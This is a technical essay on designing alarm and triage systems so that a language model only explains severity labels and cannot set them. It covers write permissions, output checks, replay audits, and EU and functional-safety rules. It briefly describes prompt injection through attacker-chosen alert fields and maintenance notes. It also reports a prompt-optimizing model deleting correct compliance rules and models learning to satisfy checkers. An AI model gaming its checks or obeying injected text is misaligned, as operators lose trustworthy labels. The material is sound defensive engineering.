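### One voice for two systems

Readers may not realise that the label and the explanation come from different parts of the system. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of chatbots for people with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Many of these chatbots divide the work much as an explain-only alarm system does. Fixed rules record measurements and trigger alerts, and a language model turns the results into advice and encouragement.

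Zhao and colleagues write that users typically perceive a single agent, and may therefore trust the generated text as much as the rules, though only the rules warrant that trust. They base this on earlier analyses of risk and did not measure it. The claim is plausible, especially for a chatbot that speaks in the first person. Alarm operators have training and use the same screen every day, so they may be better at telling generated text from the rules' output.

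The confusion could also work in the other direction. An operator who has often seen the language model give silly reasons for alarms may start to doubt the "critical" labels next to them, even when those labels come from a reliable classifier. A plant that adds explanations to a trusted alarm system should therefore ask operators whether they like the explanations and also compare how quickly they respond to correct critical alarms before and after the change. Showing on the screen which component set the label and which wrote the explanation may help, but response times would still be worth measuring.

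## What keeps the label out of the language model's reach

Designers have three ways to stop a language model from changing a label. They can tell it not to in the prompt, have software check its output and reject whatever breaks a rule, or deny it permission to write the label.

A prompt instruction is the weakest protection because language models don't always follow instructions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, a trained model grades patients' analgesia risk after abdominal surgery, and a language model puts the result into words. The researchers told the language model not to add diagnoses or treatment recommendations, which makes such additions less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also set a firmer restriction by sending it only structured results, such as the predicted probabilities and each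 factor's contribution to them, so that it couldn't misread patients' notes.

An output check works whatever the model writes, but it covers only what a programmer thought to test. In *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails*, Mandal describes a security product from Aurva in which a language model puts each incident into one of seven classes. Software rejects any other class. It also rejects "malicious intent" unless the model's evidence includes a sequence of events over time or at least one signal typical of an attacker. The model could still pass this check with evidence it had misread. Mandal states which rules the code enforces and which the prompt only requests. For example, the prompt tells the model to keep internal identifiers out of its text, but no code checks that it does.

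In *SHIELD*, the language model has no part in choosing the label. A trained classifier classifies radiology reports by whether the patient needs a referral to a bone-tumour specialist and whether the case is high-risk. A small Llama model then receives the report and the chosen class, and copies out phrases that support that class. If it picks the wrong phrases, the doctor gets a poor explanation but the same referral class.

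The table compares these systems with earlier ones.

| System | What makes the label | What the language model receives | What it may return | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampourakis and colleagues | Fixed constraints | Summary of violated constraints | Explanation, attack stage, confidence | No path from the model back to the detector |
| *SHIELD* | Trained classifier | Radiology report and class | Supporting phrases | The class comes only from the classifier |
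| *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia* | Trained model | Probabilities and contributing factors | Summary for clinicians | Restricted input and a prompt instruction |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-4o, first call | Network message and label | Evidence, risk tags, what-if edit | No label field in the second call's output |
| Mandal | Language model, within seven classes | Classified incident | Account of the evidence | Code copies the earlier class onto the text |
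| Lopes and colleagues | Trained classifier | Sensor measures, fault profiles, label | Ranking, valid or invalid mark, reasons | A separate field for the mark |
| Kern | Fixed rules | Patient description | Seven extracted values | Rules decide, but on the model's values |
| Chabane and colleagues | Weighted score | Anomalies, manuals, records | Diagnosis | Nothing: words in the diagnosis affect the score |
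| Pabalan and colleagues | Weighted vote | Clinical notes | A class | Nothing: the model has 70% of the weight |
| Zhaohui Wang | Language model | Engine data | Diagnosis with a severity | A cross-check, proposed but untested |
| Beidler and colleagues | Trained text classifier | No language model | Nothing | No language model to restrict |

Like Kong and colleagues' lock, Mandal's protects the label from the later call that writes the explanation, but a language model still chooses the label.

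### Building the separation

A plant could combine the firmest parts of these designs in four steps.

1. The classifier writes a record of each event, containing an event number, the readings, the class and the classifier's version. No other program has permission to write the class.
2. Software sends the language model a copy of the record, along with any manuals or maintenance notes that might help.
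3. For each event, the model returns the event number, a rank within the class, an explanation, and the names of the fields it used as evidence. The format has no place for a severity, and the software discards one if the model adds it.
4. The screen uses the event number to look up the classifier's record, and takes the severity from there. It takes only the rank and the text from the model.

The restriction in step 1 must also cover any tools the model can use. If the model can run database commands through a shared account, it can overwrite the class even though its answers have no severity field. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a useful rule that no component should both propose a change and apply it. In Wahi's system, language models rewrite the prompts of other models. The models that draft and grade a new prompt have no tools, and a prompt that fails a mechanical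 check is rejected even if a model approves it.

Someone could hide instructions to the model in the text it reads. Mandal points out that attackers sometimes choose the application names and web addresses that appear in security alerts. In the four-step design, a hidden instruction could change an event's explanation or its rank within its class, but not the class itself.

### Ordering alarms within a class

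In this invented example, five alarms arrive together and the model ranks them in a single list. It puts the pump bearing alarm from the first section fourth because of an old maintenance note that the sensor is unreliable.

| Alarm | Class | Model's rank | Position by class, then rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 7 level high | High | 1 | 2 |
| Compressor 2 vibration rising | High | 2 | 3 |
| Cabinet fan stopped | Low | 3 | 4 |
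| Pump 4 bearing at 71 °C and rising | Critical | 4 | 1 |
| Flow meter signal noisy | Low | 5 | 5 |

If the screen sorts alarms by the model's rank alone, an operator who spends ten minutes on each one reaches the pump after 30 minutes. The bearing was 48 minutes from its temperature limit at the start, so 18 minutes remain. The label in the record stays "critical" the whole time.

If the screen sorts by class first and uses the rank only within a class, the pump goes to the top. The model still ranks the tank above the compressor and the fan above the flow meter. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, the operator has lost ten minutes.

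Sorting by class helps less when the top class is crowded, as it was at Milford Haven. With 40 critical alarms and two minutes for each, the last one waits 78 minutes, which is too long for the pump. Within the critical class, it would be safer for software to sort alarms by the time left to respond and use the model's rank only to break ties.

### Checking the text

Software can check the model's answer before an operator reads it. The easiest check is for missing events. If the software sent events 101 to 105 and the answer covers only four of them, the software adds the fifth with standard text. It also discards any event number it didn't send.

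Invented figures are harder to catch. If the model writes that the bearing is "up 9 °C in 18 minutes" but the record contains only the readings, 62 °C and 71 °C, a search of the record for "9 °C" finds nothing and the software rejects a correct sentence. The software should calculate the rise and the duration and put both in the record. A search can also accept a wrong figure because the same number appears elsewhere in the record, such as the 4 in "pump 4". If the model has to name the field each figure came from, the software can check the figure against that field.

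The most difficult check is for prose that contradicts the label. A simple version rejects phrases like "can wait" or "no action needed" in the explanation of a critical alarm. Like the wind-turbine word list, it will sometimes misclassify a good sentence, such as "do not assume this can wait", but here the operator loses only one explanation and the label doesn't change. Mild understatement, such as calling the bearing "slightly warm", will still get through. A second language model could check for it, and its mistakes wouldn't affect the label either, because it could only reject text.

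But a strict check can remove something the operator needs to know. If the maintenance log lists the pump's sensor as faulty, the explanation should mention it. The check could allow facts that count against the label, with their source and date, but block the conclusion that the alarm is less severe. The operator would then read "the log of 3 May lists this sensor as faulty" below an alarm still marked critical.

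When a check fails, the system must display something else. Engineers can write a template for each type of alarm, and software can fill it in from the record, for example "Pump 4 bearing: 71 °C, rising 0.5 °C per minute, limit 95 °C." It makes sense to show this text immediately and add the model's explanation when it arrives. Kampourakis and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini took one to two seconds to respond, and other models take much longer. The template also covers alarms that the model never explains.

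The screen should mark the template as a substitute, and the software should count how often it appears. Wahi describes a case in which a silent fallback hid a failure. A language model was rating software code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide, so the first model stopped returning usable ratings, and the test program entered a 3 each time. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. An alarm system that silently substituted templates could likewise appear to work while every explanation failed. Aurva's product avoids this by keeping the incident and a list of the failed checks whenever it rejects an explanation, so engineers can count the failures of each check.

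The software could also have the model correct a rejected explanation, but should limit the number of attempts. Wahi allows three and warns that a model that retains the objections to its earlier drafts may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task better. For an alarm, one retry is probably enough because the template is already on the screen.

### Hidden events with intact labels

A language model that groups or summarises events can hide a critical one without changing its label. OpenNMS, which makes network-monitoring software, offers two ways to group alarms. By default, a fixed method groups alarms that are close together in time and in the network. In the experimental alternative, a language model receives the active alarms and a map of the network and decides which alarms share a cause. This could work better, since two alarms can occur close together for unrelated reasons.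 But OpenNMS warns that the model may group the same alarms differently from one cycle to the next, and users can set a cycle as short as a minute.

Suppose such a model groups the alarms from the pump bearing, the cabinet fan and the flow meter because it suspects a power fault in their shared cabinet. If the screen shows the group as one line with the severity of the first alarm, the fan's, the operator sees "low" even though the pump alarm is still recorded as "critical". The fixed method could make the same mistake, but it would do so every time, so an engineer could find it by testing.

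Software, not the model, should decide how a group of events appears. Each group should take the highest severity class among its members, and each critical event should keep its own line even when it belongs to a group. If the model writes a summary for the next shift, software should print the list of open critical events above it.

Classification also has to come before grouping. In Aurva's product, the model first groups the signals and decides whether to pursue, keep, count or suppress each group. Only the groups it pursues go on to classification, so a suppressed attack never gets a class to protect. The software also limits how many signals it sends to the model, and Mandal acknowledges that in a busy period it can drop some before grouping.

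### Review flags and raise-only rules

A plant that wants to use the model's judgement about severity can start with a review flag. Lopes and colleagues base theirs on two answers, the model's ranking of likely faults and its mark of valid or invalid. They treat the label as confirmed if the proposed fault is in the top two and the mark is valid, and as rejected if the fault is outside the top two and the mark is invalid. In any other case, an engineer has to read the model's reasons. Both answers come from a single call to one model, so a misread sensor could easily affect both, although Lopes and colleagues describe them as independent. Agreement between the two answers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate reviewers.

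In an alarm system, the model's flag would go in its own field, with the reason, the evidence and the direction of the suspected error. The label and its deadline would stay in force until an authorised person changed them. The direction affects how soon the flag needs review. If the model suspects that a low alarm should be critical, someone needs to look soon. If it suspects that a critical alarm should be low, the operator can respond to the alarm first and an engineer can review the label afterwards. Flags that suggest a lower severity could go to the engineer's queue instead of the operator's screen, because seeing them might encourage the operator to delay.

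A raise-only rule changes the label without waiting for a person. The software takes the higher of the severity classes assigned by the classifier and the language model, so the model can't downgrade a critical event. This is attractive when the classifier misses many serious cases, as XGBoost did with the surgical patients.

The rule adds false alarms. Suppose a plant has 1,000 low alarms a day and the model wrongly raises 2% of them to critical. The operators then get 20 false critical alarms on top of perhaps 10 real ones, so two out of three critical alarms are false. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, those 20 do slightly more harm than one miss, so the rule is worthwhile only if it finds more than about one extra critical event a day. If the classifier already labels 10 critical events a day correctly, it would have to be missing about one in eleven critical events, and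 the model would have to catch all the missed ones. If the model caught only half of them, the classifier would have to be missing about one in six.

Repeated readings make this worse, because the rule lets a label rise but never fall. If the model reads each alarm five times as new data arrives, and each reading has an independent 2% chance of wrongly raising the label, the chance of at least one wrong increase is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The plant would then have 96 false critical alarms a day instead of 20. Real readings wouldn't be independent, so the number would probably be lower, but it would still grow with each reading.

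The software could accept an increase in severity only at the first reading, or only when the model cites a particular kind of evidence, as Aurva's product requires for its most serious classes. It could also limit the number of increases per day and flag any further ones for review instead of applying them. A plant could first run the rule without letting it change any labels and count how many increases an engineer would have accepted.

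### Text that feeds the classifier

The language model can also affect the label through the classifier's inputs, as it could with Kern's rules and Pabalan and colleagues' XGBoost. The surest protection is to give the classifier only sensor readings and data that people entered. If the classifier needs facts from notes, the software can store each extracted value with the sentence it came from and record any missing value as unknown.

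Summaries need similar care. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, one language model summarised clinical notes and another graded symptom severity from the summaries alone. A physician compared 50 summaries with the original notes and found no clinically relevant omissions, but finding none in 50 is compatible with omissions in nearly 6% of all summaries. The researchers found that summaries worked better than full notes for identifying symptoms, but they didn't make the same comparison for severity.

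Staff can also let a language model affect the label unintentionally. If a nurse asks a language model to tidy up an incident report and the new version opens with a long introduction, the most important sentence may fall after the 150-token cut-off in Beidler and colleagues' classifier. The hospital should therefore classify the original report and store any rewritten version separately.

Generated text can also affect later labels once it enters the classifier's training data. To prevent this, the plant can mark the origin of every text and label and exclude the language model's explanations from the training set. The explanations could still influence a person who reads them before recording the final class. To check for this, a second person could grade a random sample of events from the readings and outcomes, without seeing the explanations. If the two sets of grades differ, the explanations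 may be influencing the record.

Wrong labels can do harm, as in Wahi's example of a program that reversed some contract reviewers' decisions when it loaded them. The system that was improving the prompts then deleted correct compliance rules so that its answers would match the reversed decisions. Wahi also used a language model to label 39 of the 54 collections of code in one test set, because human labels for all of them weren't practical. A plant may also lack enough human labels. If it uses generated ones, recording their origin at least lets it test the classifier on human labels alone.

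### What the controls cost

| Control | Delay | Lost context | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to write the label | None | The model can't correct an obvious mistake | Reviewing accounts and tools after each software change |
| Sorting by class first | Almost none | A wrongly graded low alarm stays near the bottom | Matching the classes of different systems |
| Text checks and templates | None for the alarm, some for the explanation | Some good explanations | A template and word list for each type of alarm |
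| Separate lines for critical events | None | Less relief from long lists in an alarm flood | Little |
| Review flag | A wait for a person before any correction | Little | Staff time for every flag |
| Raise-only rule | None for the software, longer queues for operators | None | Regular counts of false increases |
| No extracted inputs | None | Whatever only the notes contain | Manual entry of important facts |
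| No generated text in training | None | Some training examples | Records of origin and a sample of independent grades |

Few of these controls delay the alarm itself, because the classifier has already set the label and software can display it without waiting for the language model. Upkeep is a bigger burden than delay, because a plant with 500 types of alarm needs 500 templates, and someone has to revise them when the equipment changes. Engineers could generate first drafts from the master alarm database.

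Lost context is probably the biggest drawback of keeping the label out of the language model's control. A classifier that reads only sensor data can't use a maintenance note that a pump has no working spare, which could make a minor fault critical. The plant could have a person enter such facts in a fixed field, train a text classifier on the notes, or let the language model read the notes and raise a flag. A flag leaves the label too low until someone responds, so the fixed field is better for facts that often change the severity.

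## What an auditor can check and what the rules require

A plant that keeps its severity labels out of the language model's control should be able to prove it later. Suppose the bearing on pump 4 fails a month after its alarm, and an auditor asks how the system handled the warning. The auditor needs to know which readings the classifier used, which version was running, which threshold applied and who approved them. The auditor also needs to rerun the decision to check whether the same readings give the same label.

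### The record of one alarm

An invented record for the pump alarm could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | 4417, pump 4 bearing, 9 June, 14:06 |
| Inputs | 71 °C, rising 0.5 °C per minute; anomaly score 3.1; main cooling pump |
| Software | Anomaly detector 1.4, classifier 2.3, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Classifier's output | 8% probability of critical |
| Threshold | 5% |
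| Label | Critical |
| Approval | Change request 118, signed by the operations manager on 12 March |
| Explanation | Language model's version, the input it received and the text it returned |
| Display | First in the list at 14:06, acknowledged at 14:08 |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor loads version 2.3, enters the stored inputs and should get 8% and "critical" again. The auditor then enters the same inputs in the version running today. If that version gives 4%, the same alarm would no longer be critical. The new version may be better, but there should be an approved management-of-change request for it.

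The auditor should also compare the stored inputs with the plant's archive of sensor readings, because rerunning the classifier on a wrong input won't reveal the error. Even a perfect match shows only how the label was produced, so the auditor still can't tell from it whether the event was critical.

A label that a language model writes as part of its text is harder to audit. Suppose the stored answer is "Critical, because the bearing temperature is rising at constant load." The model generated that reason too, and it may not be what caused the label. The model may have chosen "critical" because an old maintenance note contained the word "urgent". The auditor could delete the note and query the model again, as in the evidence-removal tests on network messages, but only if the supplier still offers that model.

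CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, notes that language models may give different answers to the same input. It also warns that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, and that regulators may require one anyway.

Trained classifiers are not always easier to understand than language models, since a neural network gives a probability without a readable reason. But a classifier that takes a few numbers is easier to probe, because an auditor can change one reading at a time and see exactly where the label changes.

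### Replaying events with a different language model

An auditor can use a replay test to check whether the language model influences labels. The test runs stored events through a copy of the whole system several times, changing only the language model. Reproducing one label doesn't show that the model has no influence on labels in general.

| Run | What the language model returns | What a changed label would reveal |
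|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | The system needs the model's answer to set some labels |
| On | Its normal answers | The current model affects labels |
| Replaced | Answers from another version | Labels depend on which model is running |
| Arbitrary text | Blank, random or hostile answers | Some text can reach the label even if normal answers don't |

Every event must get the same label in all four runs. The software has to compare the runs event by event, not just by their totals.

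In the last and most demanding run, engineers can write answers that contain "severity: low", the number of a different event, a database command or 10,000 words of nonsense. A model that behaves well may never produce such text, but an attacker who hides instructions in a maintenance note might cause it to.

To make the result easier to trust, engineers should start the replay from the raw readings and notes, since replaying stored inputs would miss any influence the model had on those inputs. They should also reset the system's memory before each run and play the events in their original order and speed, because some faults appear only when a flood of alarms overloads the software.

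Auditors should also run the system twice with the language model off. If the labels differ between those two runs, something other than the language model is changing them. This baseline would have helped explain the small difference in the industrial attack detector's HAI results.

Engineers need to check that the test can detect label changes. They can do this by giving the language model permission to write labels in the copied system and confirming that the comparison catches the changes. If it doesn't, a result showing no changes is not evidence that the labels are outside the model's control.

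An auditor can use the same runs to compare each alarm's deadline, its position on the screen and whether it appeared. The order within a class may change when the model changes, but a critical alarm should never disappear or drop below a less severe one. Under a raise-only rule, the final labels may differ between runs, so the test should instead confirm that the classifier's label stays the same and that no final label is lower than it.

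A replay with today's classifier can't detect slower effects, such as the influence of generated explanations on the next classifier's training data.

### What 3,000 unchanged labels prove

Suppose engineers replay 3,000 independent events and no label changes. If the true rate of changes were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

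(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The upper bound on the rate of changed labels is roughly 3 divided by the number of replays, or about 0.1% here. For an operator who gets 144 alarms a day, that could still mean one changed label a week.

The bound is much weaker for critical events, which matter most. If one event in 100 is critical, the 3,000 replays include only about 30 critical events, and finding no changes among those 30 is still compatible with a change rate of up to 9.5%. To lower the bound to 0.1% for critical events, the plant would need 3,000 of them, or about 300,000 events in all. It could invent critical events to reach that number, but the bound would then apply to invented events, which may differ from real ones.

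The runs also need to be independent. Replaying 100 events 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if the labels depend mostly on the event, the test effectively covers only 100 cases and the bound is about 3%. Thousands of alarms from a single flood have the same problem.

In a system that is supposed to keep the language model fully separate from the labels, even one label that changes because of the model proves that a path between them exists. Engineers need to find that path, and shouldn't treat the change as a tolerable error rate of one in 3,000.

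### Why missing write permission is stronger evidence

A replay covers only the events and texts that someone chose to test. A bound from past events is also weak evidence about an attacker, who can look for the one input that works. If the language model has no permission to write the label, no text it produces can overwrite the label directly, including text nobody thought to test.

An auditor can check in three steps that the language model does not control severity labels. First, the auditor lists every account and tool the model's software can use. Second, the auditor tries to change a label with each of them in the test copy and confirms that the database rejects the change. Third, the auditor searches the database's own log for the period under review. Every write to the severity field should come from the classifier's account, apart from recorded corrections by authorised people.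 The log search covers all the events in the period instead of a sample.

According to CISA, plants typically run predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business network, where the language models may use data exported from the control network. If the connection only carries data outwards, the language model cannot send anything back to the control system. CISA describes this arrangement as common practice, not as a requirement.

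Permissions can change, though, and an administrator may add a tool without noticing that it shares an account with the classifier. Permissions also don't cover the indirect routes, such as the classifier's inputs or the order of the alarm list. A plant should therefore check permissions after each software change and use the replay test to look for forgotten paths.

### What to retest after a change

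If the severity classifier is separate from the language model, the plant doesn't have to measure the classifier's recall again when a supplier updates or withdraws the language model. It still has to test the new model's text and ordering.

| Change | What to retest | What can stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | Text checks, order within each class, replay test, operators' response | Classifier and threshold |
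| Retrained classifier | Recall on the critical class, false alarms, threshold | Language model, apart from a sample of explanations |
| New threshold | Misses, false alarms and the operators' workload | Classifier's probabilities |
| New type of sensor | Anomaly detector, classifier, threshold and text checks | Write permissions, if no software changed |

The saving in the first row holds only if the language model supplies none of the classifier's inputs. If the model extracts facts from notes, a new version may extract different facts, so the plant has to test the labels again.

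When a language model sets the labels itself, every update requires a full test of recall. The plant could reuse its recorded critical cases, but if engineers adjust the new prompt until it does well on those cases, they need new ones to test it fairly. Critical cases are rare, so collecting enough of them can take years.

Continuous learning would remove much of the benefit of keeping severity labels out of the language model's control. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour its developers tested. A classifier that retrains itself every night would have this problem even if no language model were involved.

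The whole system still needs testing, including the operator. A new language model might write explanations that take 40 seconds to read instead of 10, or move the pump from first to third among the critical alarms. The labels would be the same, but the operator would reach the pump later. The plant could run drills on recorded events with the old and new models and compare how soon operators take the right action. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and a replay test can't measure whether operators do this.

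### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An alarm system at a waterworks could fall into this category, but one at a chemical plant probably wouldn't, though a separate rule can make AI in some regulated products high-risk.

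The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The amendment's introduction excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance.

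A language model that only explains alarms looks like user assistance, while a classifier that grades dangerous pressures at a waterworks looks more like a safety component. Separating them might therefore keep the language model out of the high-risk category. But a supplier that sells both as one system would probably have to treat the whole system as high-risk. Even on its own, the language model could fall under the part of the safety component definition that covers failure, if a misleading explanation could persuade an operator to ignore a danger.

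The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that accompanies draft guidelines, classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. It excludes a system that detects such anomalies for an operator to check. Many alarm systems fit both descriptions, so it is hard to tell in practice which ones are high-risk.

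The Commission also excludes software that warns a grid control centre of likely outages. One reason it gives is that a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage, which is true of false alarms but doesn't address missed ones. Its better reason is that the grid has other safeguards and can run safely without the software.

Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks is also outside the category, so the GPT-4o monitor for Modbus messages would probably not be high-risk. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the draft guidelines a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once.

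#### Logging and human oversight

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The full article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes. The sample record for the pump would be one reasonable way to comply, but the article doesn't mention thresholds or approvals.

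Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the design should help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An authorised person must therefore still be able to correct a label that the language model can't change.

Neither article requires a separate classifier or forbids a language model from setting severity. A supplier that let a language model set severity would still have to meet the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management.

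#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

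The amendment doesn't settle whether replacing a language model counts as a significant design change. If the model only explains alarms, a supplier can fairly argue that replacing it doesn't count. It would be much harder to argue that letting the model start setting severity labels is a minor change.

A related term, "substantial modification", applies to systems that have already gone through the Act's conformity assessment. It covers changes that the supplier did not plan for in that assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A supplier could therefore describe in advance how it will replace the language model, with the replay test as a condition.

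### Functional-safety guidance

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as automatic shutdowns, working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it, and IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries. ISO/IEC wrote in TR 5469 that mature functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. TR 5469 provides information and possible methods but sets no requirements.

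Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, show how a designer might use it. Their system helps operators while hydrogen ships are being refuelled. If hydrogen leaks, trained models estimate the leak rate and forecast where the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A conventional controller shuts down the operation when the gas reaches its flammable limit, regardless of what the models forecast.

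TR 5469 grades such a system by usage level and technology class. The usage level runs from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, for AI that is outside the safety function and can't affect it. The technology class runs from I to III. Engineers can develop and review class I AI with existing methods, but not class III AI. Flehmig and colleagues place their forecasts at level D because the shutdown is independent, and conclude that existing measures for reducing risk are enough.

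The shutdown and the forecast can use the same sensors, just as a classifier and a language model can read the same event, as long as nothing from the forecast reaches the shutdown. This is close to the reasoning behind an explain-only design, but TR 5469 doesn't require it. Flehmig and colleagues list three arrangements suggested there: a backup without AI, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several models whose outputs go to a vote. The third could include a language model.

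A successor that sets requirements is being developed. Germany's standards body, DIN, describes the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 in its project listing *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

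Level D is harder to claim for an alarm that depends on a person. TR 5469 includes non-technical measures in functional safety, and a plant may count the operator's response to an alarm as one of them. A language model that delays the operator then affects the safety function even if it can't change the label. The hydrogen system mostly avoids this problem because its shutdown works without anyone reading the forecast. If pump 4 had an automatic trip at 95 °C, a misleading explanation could still cause an unnecessary stoppage, but the trip would not depend on the operator. Without the trip, the plant would have to include the explanation in its safety case.
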